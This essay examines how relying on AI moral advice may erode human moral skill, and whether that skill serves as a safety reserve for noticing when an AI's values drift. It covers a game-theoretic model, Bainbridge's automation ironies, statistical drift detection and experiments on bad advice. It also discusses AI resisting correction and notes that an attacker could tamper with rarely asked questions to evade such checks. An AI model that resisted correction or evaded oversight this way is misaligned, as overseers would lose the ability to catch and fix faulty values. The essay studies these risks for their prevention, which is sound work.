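People usually get advice only when they ask for it, and they may leave out the fact that matters most, like the laptop seller who asks only where to get the best price. Suppose a man and his sister inherit their mother's house in equal shares. He wants to keep it and asks an AI what a fair price for his sister's half would be. The AI asks what the house is worth, whether there are debts on it, and whether either of them has paid for repairs. He truthfully answers that it is worth $300,000, with no debts and no repairs. The AI suggests $150,000 and recommends an independent valuation.

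This is a good answer to his question, but he hasn't mentioned that his sister gave up her job and lived in the house for six years to look after their mother. He thinks of the house as the place where she was living anyway, and it hasn't occurred to him that those years have anything to do with the price. If he had mentioned them, the AI might have told him that an equal split doesn't account for six years of unpaid work, and that he should talk to his sister before naming a figure.

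A thorough adviser might well ask who had cared for the mother, since this often comes up in inheritances. It would be less likely to ask whether he had once told his sister that she could stay in the house as long as she liked. The adviser can't ask about every fact of this sort, so the user needs some idea of which ones matter.

So even a perfect adviser can help only as far as its user notices and describes what is at stake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the brother recognises 90 of every 100 situations that raise a moral question, and mentions the important facts in 90% of those. If he always consulted a perfect adviser, it would have the facts it needs in 81 of the 100. If both figures fell to 80%, it would have them in only 64. He may do the right thing in the other 36 out of habit or luck, but not because the adviser is accurate.

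He would have to notice these things without an adviser too. Relying on advice makes matters worse only if it weakens his ability to notice, and there is little direct evidence that it does. Although Sliwa is defending moral testimony, she gives a reason to suspect that it might. She compares learning to recognise unfairness to learning to read X-rays, where people have to see many cases before they can tell signs of disease from meaningless blotches. Someone who sends every difficult case to an adviser without looking at it closely may not learn to recognise unfairness.

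Noticing may also depend on feeling. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang 2026), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, sets out the Aristotelian view that feelings are part of moral perception. On this view, people see that another person's suffering matters partly because they feel pained by it. A brother who feels nothing about his sister's six years of caring would be less likely to mention them, and Howell doubts that moral advice supplies the missing feelings.

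Defenders of AI advice could reply that an always-present assistant could notice things for its user. Like Savulescu and Maslen's adviser, it would monitor the user's surroundings. An assistant that had followed the family's messages for six years would have a record of what the sister had done, and could mention it before her brother named a price.

That would deal with the case of the house, but the assistant would need information about the lives of people who had not agreed to share it, starting with the sister. It could still miss a promise that the brother made in person and nobody wrote down. It would also need to judge when to interrupt, because almost any decision affects somebody. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, warns that if assistants made decisions for business executives, it might be hard in practice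 to tell when those decisions touched on moral matters. An adviser could answer every moral question correctly and still be poor at recognising one, so this reply holds only if AI is reliable at both.

### Wanting to do what the advice recommends

Accurate advice does no good if people don't follow it. Howell points out that someone can learn from a reliable source that she ought to give a lot of money to the needy without feeling any inclination to do so. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that people who act on unexplained advice may behave better while their motives stay the same, and that they will go back to their old ways if the adviser becomes unavailable. Hills thinks this gap between belief and motivation is possible but not inevitable. Some people do become motivated after being told that something is right, and others see for themselves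 that it is right and don't much care.

Ao and Wu (2026) use game theory in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* to describe how AI could reduce moral motivation in a whole population. Their "moral AI" acts for its user in dealings with other people rather than giving advice, and it can only cooperate.

In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. In their example, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Selfish people care only about points. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, as if it were worth 3 extra points, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator (worth 6 to them) than cheat one (worth 5). Nobody can see which type anyone else is.

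Without AI, a conditional cooperator will cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other player will too. If only 40% of people are conditional cooperators, that chance is at most 40%, so she defects. Everyone else defects too, and each player earns 1 point.

Now each player chooses an AI to act for them, either a moral AI or an unconstrained one that can cooperate or defect. The other player sees the choice before acting. If a conditional cooperator has an unconstrained AI and meets a player with a moral AI, she knows she can't be cheated, so she cooperates. A selfish player in the same position defects, because that earns him 5 points instead of 3. He never chooses the moral AI, since it would stop him from defecting.

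The moral AI helps its user only when she meets a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI, who would otherwise have defected. As more conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, there are fewer such people for its user to meet, while the risk from selfish players stays the same, so adoption stops short of 100%. When conditional cooperators are 40% of the population, 70% of them adopt it. Everyone then earns more on average than the 1 point they got before, but selfish people gain the most.

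Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings gradually becomes more common. Their formulas give these results as the population changes:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using moral AI | Their average points | Average points of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

As conditional cooperators become rarer, a moral AI is less likely to meet someone who will return its cooperation, so fewer people want one. When conditional cooperators fall to one in six people, nobody uses it. Everyone defects again and earns the same, so the mix of types stops changing. The moral AI brings about cooperation for a while but leaves fewer people who want to cooperate. Without it, conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, because neither type would have earned more than the other.

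The result can change if people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI they chose. Ao and Wu show that everyone might then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone who hasn't. Selfish people go along with this because otherwise nobody will deal with them. Both types then earn 3 points. But this is only one of the stable patterns of behaviour in the model. In others, selfish people still earn more, and the model doesn't determine which pattern will arise.

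The model contains no data about real people. Ao and Wu say it describes changes in how common different preferences are, not how any one person's moral preferences erode. It also leaves out reputation and repeated dealings with the same people, which often discourage cheating. Above all, the moral AI cooperates with everyone, whereas a good adviser would tell its user not to trust a known cheat. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about AI agents that other people can exploit than about accurate advice. It does show that a technology can improve behaviour at first and still make the motives behind that behaviour less common.

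### Whether moral skill is valuable in itself

Vallor thinks that moral skill has value apart from its results, and that people would be "diminished as creatures" if they could not act justly or compassionately without the help of machines. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai agree, and contrast moral skill with map-reading, which is useful only for finding the way. They accept that someone who stops reading maps may learn something more useful, but think that getting better at cooking or driving could not make up for losing the ability to judge morally.

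Landes, Voinea and Uszkai support this with two claims. The first is that moral skill leads to a virtuous character. This makes the skill valuable for what it produces, so people wouldn't need it if they could become virtuous in some other way. The second is that moral skill is an integral part of being human, even when it never develops into virtue. This would give the skill value of its own, but someone who doesn't already believe the claim may want an argument for it.

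Yang finds a reason for people to keep making their own moral decisions in the work of Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who draw on Aristotle. On their view, a good human life consists partly in reasoning well, which includes using practical wisdom to decide how to act. People who leave those decisions to AI therefore lose part of a good life, even if AI decides better than they would. But someone who took AI advice only on her hardest questions would still use practical wisdom in the rest of her life, so this is mainly an argument against handing over nearly all decisions.

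Even if moral skill is valuable in itself, developing it may harm other people. Suppose the brother remembers his sister's six years of caring but decides to work out a fair price alone, because he wants to become a better judge. He gets some useful practice, but his mistake leaves her with $20,000 less than she should receive. Sliwa thinks that people who avoid advice they believe is reliable are blameworthy, and even more so if they avoid it to give their own actions more moral worth. Enoch's argument about the risk of wronging others also favors taking such advice.

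Patients accept some treatment from trainee doctors, and hospitals let trainees practise because future patients will need experienced doctors. If AI moral advice is accurate and will stay so, the brother's practice lacks this justification, because nobody will later need his judgment in that way, and his sister gets nothing in return for her $20,000.

Even if this objection succeeds, moral skill could still have value of its own, since something valuable can be outweighed. The objection is also weaker when a mistake would harm only the user. The brother may reasonably decide without advice how much of his own money to give to charity, if he doesn't owe it to anyone.

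### Which losses make outcomes worse

Suppose the brother has an adviser that is always accurate and available. It notices every moral question for him, and he does whatever it recommends. His sister gets a fair price. He may not understand why it is fair or feel anything about what she did, but she is no worse off for that. He has lost something that matters only if understanding, feeling or judging for himself has value apart from its results.

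If he has to notice moral questions himself and misses one, his sister may lose money even though every answer he gets is accurate. She may also lose money if he gets the right answer but doesn't care enough to act on it. And if she asks why he chose that figure, he needs to understand the reasons, or at least remember them, to answer her properly.

The argument that the loss is harmless relies on an accuracy premise about how people act, so accurate answers alone do not make the premise true. Someone who cares only about outcomes still has reason to want people to notice moral questions and to care about doing right. She has less reason to want them to be good at weighing considerations, unless people who stop doing so also become worse at noticing moral questions.

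## The argument that human judgment is a safety reserve

Nobody has a reason to check an adviser that is always accurate. The argument for a safety reserve starts from the possibility that an adviser was accurate last year and no longer is. It has five premises:

1. The values that an AI acts on may change for the worse.
2. A good record from before a change is weak evidence about the system after it.
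3. To notice that the AI's values have become worse, people need a standard that does not come from the AI.
4. Human moral competence is such a standard.
5. Moral competence fades without use.

On this argument, people who rely on AI moral advice should keep exercising their own moral competence so that somebody notices when the advice goes wrong. The premises don't establish how many people have to do this, or whether something less demanding, such as a second AI system, could provide the standard for checking the advice instead.

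Values can change for the worse through drift or corruption, and the argument requires only that such changes are likely enough to be worth insuring against.

The premise about past records is a reply to the best reason for trusting an adviser, that it has done well so far. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out a strict version of that reason, which he calls AI preemptionism. On this view, if a system is more reliable than its user at finding the truth, the user should replace her own reasons with its verdicts, because adding a worse judge's reasons lowers accuracy. Lange rejects the view, partly because AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt as people do, which makes their failures harder to spot.

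A record of reliable moral advice is also evidence mainly about the model that gave the advice. When a company replaces that model, the old record still counts for something, since the same company made both, but sensible users would check the new model's advice for themselves. Chatbot users may not know that the model has changed.

A defender could appeal to the developer's record instead, arguing that if the last thirty updates all went well, the next one probably will too. But even if 9.5% of updates made the advice worse, a run of thirty good ones would still happen about one time in twenty. The record also depends on somebody having judged that those thirty updates were good.

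Asking the AI whether its values have become worse doesn't help much, since its answer would depend on those same values. A saved list of its old answers would be more useful, because anyone could put the same questions to the new version and see which answers differ. But someone would still have to use moral judgment to decide whether the new answers are worse.

Human moral competence can serve as the standard only if it is independent of the AI. A person who learned moral judgment from the AI would be measuring the AI against itself. Human checkers may also miss shared faults, which are errors they have in common with the AI. Language models learn from human writing, so they and their users probably share some faults from the start.

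### Bainbridge's irony

A well-known source for the premise that competence fades without use is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave him the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate, and expect him to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

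Bainbridge explains why the operator gets worse at taking over. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. His understanding of the plant also suffers, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the result. The job has also become harder, because he takes over only when something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

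This problem gets worse as the machine improves, because an operator whose machine rarely fails gets hardly any practice. Bainbridge therefore suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. People could lose moral skill over generations in the same way.

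The World Economic Forum's 2026 opinion piece *The oversight paradox* applies the same reasoning to AI regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but overseers stay competent by doing the work that the AI now does for them. The law can therefore give overseers the power to intervene without ensuring that they know when to use it.

The laptop seller's moral skill might fade more slowly than a plant operator's skill, because he meets small moral questions all day and will settle many of them without his phone, while an operator may have no other plant to practise on. But the seller is less likely to find out that he needs his skill. When a plant fails, a temperature usually rises or an alarm sounds. Bainbridge worried about the exceptions, in which automatic controls compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until nobody can stop it, and she wanted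 automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI adviser whose values have drifted does not fail obviously, because it still produces four well-written sentences in favour of the $300.

People can read the advice without monitoring it. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Factories tried to solve this by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who has read 500 sensible answers from the same assistant is unlikely to read the next one closely.

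### Recognising a good adviser

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi described what he called the credentials problem, which is that recognising a moral expert seems to take moral expertise. A driver can tell that a mechanic is good because the car starts. A moral expert provides good advice, but a person who can't tell good moral advice from bad can't use it to recognise the expert. Since a person who can tell doesn't need the expert, Cholbi concluded that the people who need moral experts can never identify them.

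Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, traces the problem to two features of morality. It has no test whose result outsiders can understand, and no other field with such a test seems to depend on it. Particle physics also lacks such a test, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subject with both features a cognitive island.

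Nguyen rejects Cholbi's conclusion because hardly anyone is a complete beginner in morality. In one of his examples, a man with generally sound judgment knows that he is insensitive about race. He plans a Day of the Dead costume for Halloween, and his friend Jed tells him it is offensive. The man can't see why, but he has found Jed clear-sighted on moral questions he can judge himself, so he trusts Jed and wears a different costume. People can even recognise better moral judgment than their own. If an adviser's arguments keep changing a person's mind, and her earlier views then look naive to her, she has some reason to think the adviser understands more than she does.

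Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, also defend deferring to moral experts. They think the case against it looks stronger than it is because philosophers focus on overall verdicts about what is right. For example, a user who can't check whether a chatbot's verdict on a hard case is correct may still be able to check whether it took into account a promise someone had made.

These replies work for people who already have some moral competence. Nguyen's man can trust Jed about the costume because he can judge Jed on other matters. If he had referred all those matters to an adviser for ten years, he would have less to judge Jed by. Cholbi's argument fails for ordinary adults because they are not beginners, but deskilling would make them something like beginners again. People who never acquired the skill would be in that position from the start.

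Nguyen adds that moral advisers can't act as a safety net for someone whose judgment has gone badly wrong. A racist will tend to pick racist advisers, who confirm his views and lead him to pick even worse advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and argues that it can happen to people who are honestly trying to check themselves. A person who has learned distorted judgment from a faulty AI could end up in the same position, because the AI's answers would seem right to her even as they got worse.

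Friends usually offer some protection against moral mistakes. Nguyen observes that people who hear no objection from trustworthy friends take this as evidence that they have done nothing very wrong, because a good friend would have said something. This works as long as the friends form their own views. If they all consult the same assistant, their silence is no more informative than the assistant's.

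*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) examines a related difficulty that the philosopher Sarah McGrath raised in 2008. She argued that any independent check on moral expertise would itself be seriously controversial. An eye exam can show whose sight is poor, but there is no comparable exam for moral judgment. McGrath allowed that some people might be much better than others at moral questions, but claimed that nobody is in a position to identify them.

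Moral advice can't be checked against observed outcomes the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days and it rains on about 70 of them, she is well calibrated, and anyone can confirm this by counting the wet days. But if an AI tells 100 sellers to keep their promises and claims to be 70% confident each time, someone has to judge the cases to find out whether it was right in about 70 of them. Richter makes a similar distinction between cancer-detection systems, which developers can test for safety, and moral advice, for which they have no agreed correct answers.

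Nguyen points out that McGrath's difficulty is about settling disputes, whereas Cholbi's is about one person's search for an adviser. A user might have excellent grounds for thinking that her assistant has started to undervalue promises but have no way to prove this to the company that makes the assistant. Philosophers could hardly settle the matter for her. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise but disagree about what it consists of.

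If people cannot test moral judgments directly, agreement between people is one of the few signs that a judgment is sound. McGrath counts philosophers' failure to agree as a reason to doubt that they are experts. But agreement is good evidence only if people reach their views independently. If most of a country gets its moral views from one or two models, widespread agreement mainly shows how many people use them. Moral deskilling would therefore remove some of the little evidence people have about which advisers are good.

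Sherman thinks McGrath goes too far, because even without identifying experts, people can sometimes tell that one side of a dispute is more likely to be wrong from its false factual beliefs, fallacies or obvious bias. McGrath came to accept that the opponents of slavery had good reason to think themselves better placed to judge the issue than its defenders, many of whom made money from it. This sort of evidence could expose some kinds of corruption. An auditor who finds payments from a resale website to an employee of the AI company can suspect the assistant's advice on selling laptops without having a view about promises. Value drift is harder to detect this way because it involves no such payments.

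### How a weaker judge can notice a change

A checker does not have to be as good as the AI. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates this.

A woman puts yes-or-no moral questions to an AI and writes down her own answer before she reads the AI's. The AI is right with probability *a* and she is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so their rate of disagreement is

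*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*) = *h* + *a*(1 − 2*h*).

If the AI's accuracy falls by *d*, the rate rises by *d*(2*h* − 1). The rise is larger the better she is, and it disappears if she is right only half the time, when she might as well toss a coin. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 99% to 70%:

| The person | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | Cases needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 10.8% | 34% | about 16 |
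| Right 75% of the time | 25.5% | 40% | about 60 |
| Right 60% of the time | 40.2% | 46% | about 450 |
| Copies the AI | 0% | 0% | never notices |

The last column assumes that she knows the old rate from her notes, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. It uses a standard approximation; an exact calculation gives 19 cases instead of 16 for the best judge. If she asks one question a day, she notices the fall within about two weeks if she is right 90% of the time, two months at 75%, and fifteen months at 60%.

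The person who is right 90% of the time is a much worse judge than the AI was at 99%. In any single disagreement she should probably have given way, because the AI was right in 92% of them. But she can follow its advice every time and still count their disagreements, and if these become much more frequent, she has a reason to investigate. After the AI's accuracy falls, she is right in 79% of their disagreements, so always giving way has become a bad policy. She can find this out as long as her judgment is independent of the AI's and better than chance.

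The model can also help estimate how many people need to keep the skill. Thirty people who are right 60% of the time could collect 450 cases by answering fifteen questions each, provided somebody pools their notes and they don't all make the same mistakes. One person who is right 90% of the time would need only 16 cases. A few good judges could replace many poor ones, though a small group is easier to fool or bribe.

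### When disagreement misleads

The assumption of independent errors is doing most of the work. The rate of disagreement measures how far the person and the AI differ, which is not the same as how good the AI is. Suppose the AI's answers change on 50 questions out of 1,000 while hers stay the same:

| What changes on the 50 questions | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The AI goes wrong where both were right | 50 more |
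| The AI goes wrong where she was already wrong | 50 fewer |
| The AI becomes right where both were wrong | 50 more |
| The AI becomes right where only she was right | 50 fewer |

An AI can get worse while its user agrees with it more. This happens if she is wrong on most of the questions where the AI has gone wrong, even if she is accurate in general. Their errors are likely to overlap if the AI drifts towards what its users like to hear, because it then goes wrong where they are already inclined to. They are also likely to overlap if her views have followed the AI's over the years. In that case, writing down her answer before she sees the AI's doesn't provide an independent check, because she learned her answer from the AI.

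Drift may also affect only rare cases. Suppose the AI starts getting every question about parents with dementia wrong, and these make up 2% of the questions people ask. For the person who is right 90% of the time, overall disagreement rises from 10.8% to about 12.4%, and she needs about 2,500 cases to notice. If she tests that kind of question separately, two cases are enough. She would disagree with the faulty AI on both 81% of the time, but with a sound one only about 1% of the time. However, she has to think of testing those questions and answer them well herself. An attacker who understood this would tamper with the AI's answers to questions that few people ask.

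Both difficulties make moral competence look more valuable in one way and less in another. A skilled person can guess where trouble is likely and look there, which a mechanical tally of disagreements can't do. But individual skill doesn't help with an error that everybody shares, and a reserve of people from one culture who learned from the same books may have many such errors.

### Checking a better judge

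An increase in disagreement may also mean that the AI has improved. If the AI corrects a mistake it used to share with its user, she sees a new disagreement, just as she would if it had introduced a new mistake.

Sherman discusses the philosopher David Killoren's argument that most people in history probably found slavery acceptable, and that many of its defenders knew the same facts as its opponents. If an AI adviser in a slave-owning society accepted slavery as its users did, then told them after an update to free their slaves, most of them would conclude that something had gone badly wrong with it. If they could correct it, they would make it worse while believing that their safety reserve had worked.

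Sherman's evidence about bias and false beliefs could help some of them. An owner might notice that he has a great deal of money at stake, or that his beliefs about race are false, and so have reason to doubt himself instead of the AI. A rise in disagreement should therefore lead to an inquiry, and people shouldn't reverse the change until they have examined both sides' reasons. But they would have to use the same judgment that is in question. The AI's explanation may persuade them because it is right, or because the system is good at persuading.

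Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in control rooms. If engineers install a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a decision, the operator who has to decide whether to accept the computer's answer has "an impossible task". She thought that if an operator must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer needs to use methods and work at a pace he can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. An AI adviser could work under the same restriction, giving advice only where it can explain its reasons to an ordinary adult. People would then lose any good advice that depends on reasons they can't follow.

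The problem grows as AI improves. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that of 100 updates, ten correct a mistake that people share with the AI and two introduce a mistake that people would catch. If all twelve raise disagreement by a similar amount, improvements cause ten of the twelve alarms. An AI only as good as its users would probably have fewer shared mistakes to correct for each new one it made, though this is a guess about how such systems develop.

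This is the hardest objection to the safety reserve, because keeping people in practice does not remove it. People with better judgment mistake fewer improvements for faults, but they will still make some of these mistakes if an AI's moral judgment is far beyond theirs. The reserve is most useful on questions that people already answer well. If an assistant begins to recommend cheating business partners or neglecting children, its users have little reason to worry that it has discovered a moral truth they had missed. The reserve is least useful on questions where people do no better than chance, and they may not know which questions those are.

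In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks and acts in humanity's best interests. People would then have to choose between making their own decisions, with worse results, and submitting to the AI. Krook compares submission to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who can't manage them. He holds that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. Someone who cares mainly about results would find this a poor reason to accept worse decisions, especially when other people bear the consequences.

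But Krook's choice arises only if people know that the AI acts in their interests. If they don't know this, they may reasonably keep the power to correct the AI even though they expect to be wrong in most disagreements with it.

### The developers' case for human correction

Some AI developers now make this case. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, published a constitution describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems and, for now, to put this ahead of its own broader ethical judgment. Anthropic explains that its training methods are imperfect. A model could come out of training with mistaken values and fail to detect them, and nobody can yet verify a model's values well enough to rule this out.

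Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may object openly and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. The drawback is that there could be cases in which such resistance would be right. Anthropic accepts this drawback because it thinks AI systems that escape human control are too dangerous while people understand so little about what motivates them.

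Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI's values have gone wrong. If they have, human correction prevents a loss of size *L*. If they haven't, people interfere with a sound system and do damage of size *C*. Keeping the power to correct the AI is worthwhile if *L* is more than 99 times *C*. That condition is easy to meet if the loss would be catastrophic and interfering would mean a few months of poorer advice, but harder if the AI is making decisions that save many lives and people keep overruling it. These values will probably change, since better ways of verifying an AI's values would lower the 1% and better AI judgment would raise *C*.

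The calculation also assumes that the people correcting the AI are competent. If they catch only half of the failures, *L* has to be more than 198 times *C*. If they also overrule sound advice more often, *C* goes up as well. The developers' case therefore gets weaker if the reserve of human moral competence runs down. This applies most directly to the people who train and audit AI systems, since they do most of the correcting. But a company's own staff are poorly placed to catch corruption that starts inside the company, so some competent people have to be outside it.

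Lange offers a similar case that concerns the accuracy of beliefs and does not depend on catastrophe. He thinks people should treat the output of a highly reliable AI as a strong reason to add to their own reasons. By default they would defer to it, but they would hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
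- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange hopes this rule will keep people engaged and slow the loss of their expertise. It is sensible for a doctor using a diagnostic system, since the hospital will eventually learn who had cancer. But for moral advice, each of the four conditions requires someone with moral competence. Evidence that an adviser is biased in its treatment of promises has to come from someone who can judge promises. No human will be comparably reliable if everyone has stopped practising, and a user who overlooks the six years her sister spent caring for their mother won't realise she knows something the AI doesn't. And since Lange's users defer in all other situations, they might not get enough practice to stay good at recognising these four.

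### Whether reliable advice makes the reserve unnecessary

The argument for a reserve is about what happens when AI advice changes. A defender of AI advice may still reply that nobody needs a reserve if the advice is reliable, but that doesn't answer the argument if "reliable" means accurate now.

If "reliable" means accurate through all future changes, people will never need the reserve, and the time they spend maintaining it won't make them safer. But they can't act on this unless they know it. Similarly, it is sensible for a family to buy fire insurance even if their house never burns down.

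An audit may show people that their AI adviser is reliable. But it supports giving up moral skill, which takes years to acquire, only if it also covers the models that will replace this one, or if people can rebuild the skill before a bad model does harm.

The reply therefore succeeds only if the advice will stay accurate and people know that it will. A developer could come closer to meeting these conditions by freezing the adviser, so that people keep using the system with the good record. Freezing it prevents retraining from changing its values, and makes tampering easier to detect, because anyone with an authentic copy can compare it with the version in use. But the frozen adviser would still face situations that didn't exist when its developer trained it, and its values could become outdated.

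It is safe for everyone to give up moral skill only if an independent check that involves no human moral judgment shows that the AI's advice is reliable. McGrath's argument implies that no uncontroversial check of this kind can show that moral advice is correct. Testing for contradictory answers can reveal a faulty adviser, but passing the test doesn't prove that an adviser is sound.

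## Experiments on whether people notice bad moral advice

Human moral skill works as a safety reserve only if people notice bad advice. In recent experiments, people with ordinary moral competence noticed absurd advice, but bad advice that sounded reasonable often swayed them. They also preferred an adviser that flattered them to one that didn't.

### An adviser with a bad record

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments with British adults. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, including the laptop one, each with advice from GPT-4o. The advice always favored the selfish choice for some participants and the unselfish choice for others. The researchers falsely told half the participants that the advice came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then used a slider to indicate what should be done, scored from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish).

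People who had read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who had read unselfish advice. They rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100, while the other group rated the unselfish advice at 79. Nobody answered before reading the advice, so the selfish advice may have swayed people despite their low opinion of it, or the unselfish advice may have caused most of the difference. Participants considered the philosopher slightly more reliable than ChatGPT, but he was no more persuasive.

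The second experiment measured 490 participants' judgments before and after they asked an AI system two questions of their own. The participants thought they were helping to test a new system, called AdviceAI, by rating its answers. Each first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, mixed in with five others, and then asked their questions. AdviceAI was really GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to give half the participants useless advice. For example, when someone asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended "daily interpretive dance sessions" and at least three varieties of potted plant.

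AdviceAI also advised participants on one of the other dilemmas. They then saw the laptop or used-car dilemma again, and this time AdviceAI appeared to give the same sensible-sounding advice the researchers had used in the first experiment.

Participants did notice the dancing. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the absurd version's advice at −33 and the sensible version's at 38. But its poor record did not make its later advice detectably less persuasive. The researchers' regression estimates imply these average shifts in judgment:

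| AdviceAI's earlier answers | After unselfish advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 6 points less selfish | 18 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 11 points less selfish | 18 points more selfish |

The advice created a gap of 24 points between the two groups who had a sensible adviser, and 29 points between the two who had an absurd one. That difference could easily be chance. Chance could also have hidden a reduction in AdviceAI's influence caused by the bad record, but only of about a fifth at most.

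So participants noticed that the adviser was bad but didn't protect their own judgments from it. This matters for the safety reserve because recognizing a bad adviser and resisting its influence have different uses. A developer who read the ratings would have known within minutes that something was wrong with AdviceAI, but a user with nobody to report to would have gained very little from disliking it. The dislike also faded quickly, as people who had seen the absurd answers raised their average rating from −33 to about 1 after reading the one sensible-sounding answer.

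A charitable explanation is that participants may have ignored the record because they were judging the reasons for themselves, and an unreliable adviser can still give a good reason. If so, they were using the competence that the reserve requires.

### Whether people weigh the reasons

Landes and colleagues tested this explanation in their third experiment, with 663 people. Everyone first asked the sensible AdviceAI questions and then got selfish advice. One group read the original reasons. A second group read a bare recommendation, followed by a restatement of the dilemma to keep the length equal. The third group read absurd reasons. For the laptop, these included a claim that "laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated" if sold for only $200, and a prediction from fortune-telling squirrels.

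The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice. The absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way, so they ended up less selfish than they would have been with no advice. The researchers found no significant difference between the original reasons and the bare recommendation. However, the average shift across those two groups was 8.4 points, so the original reasons must have moved people by about 10, and a study of this size would usually fail to detect a real difference of 3 points. The recommendation itself therefore accounted for most of the shift towards selfishness, and possibly all of it.

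So the charitable explanation mostly fails. Landes and colleagues think participants checked only whether the advice seemed good enough, much as someone skims AI-written code for obvious errors before running it. If they saw no obvious fault, they deferred to some extent. They judged each case separately and gave little weight to the adviser's history.

This habit helps the reserve in one way, since a good record won't make people complacent if they pay little attention to it, and the third group reacted at once when a previously sensible adviser began giving absurd reasons about squirrels. But they had known AdviceAI for only a few minutes, hardly long enough to become complacent. The researchers also hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would move people in the opposite direction, and they advise caution about that result until someone replicates it.

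The shifts were modest. In the two groups without absurd reasons, the average answer fell from 25 to 17, which is still on the unselfish side. But participants mostly reported that AdviceAI hadn't affected their answers, so a company would learn little by asking its users whether its advice influenced them.

Other researchers also found that reasons added nothing, this time with a much harder dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each person read one piece of advice, for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Half of the advice included an argument. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. These are the percentages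 who then thought it right to push the stranger:

| Supposed source | Advice in favor, with argument | Advice in favor, no argument | Advice against, with argument | Advice against, no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | 75% | 78% | 18% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 77% | 27% | 23% |

The direction of the advice changed the result by 43 to 59 percentage points, depending on the source and the argument. This is a much larger effect than in the laptop study, although percentages of people and points on a slider aren't directly comparable. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that advice may offer people an easy way to escape a moral dilemma. That would explain why they didn't need an argument. It would also mean that people rely on advice most when they find a question hardest, which is when they are least able to check it.

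Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to their adviser but found the advice more plausible, even though the wording was the same. Krügel and colleagues think people may first decide to follow advice and then justify doing so. The results are limited to people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022 and report that it has since stopped taking sides on this dilemma.

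Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch showing that people often go along with a group that unanimously gives a wrong answer. At a laboratory owned by the Russian bank Sberbank, 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas about life and death. A control group answered alone. On 12 of the dilemmas, the other three groups heard an answer that went against common moral views. One group heard it from people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. The other two heard it from a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, and for one of these groups the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

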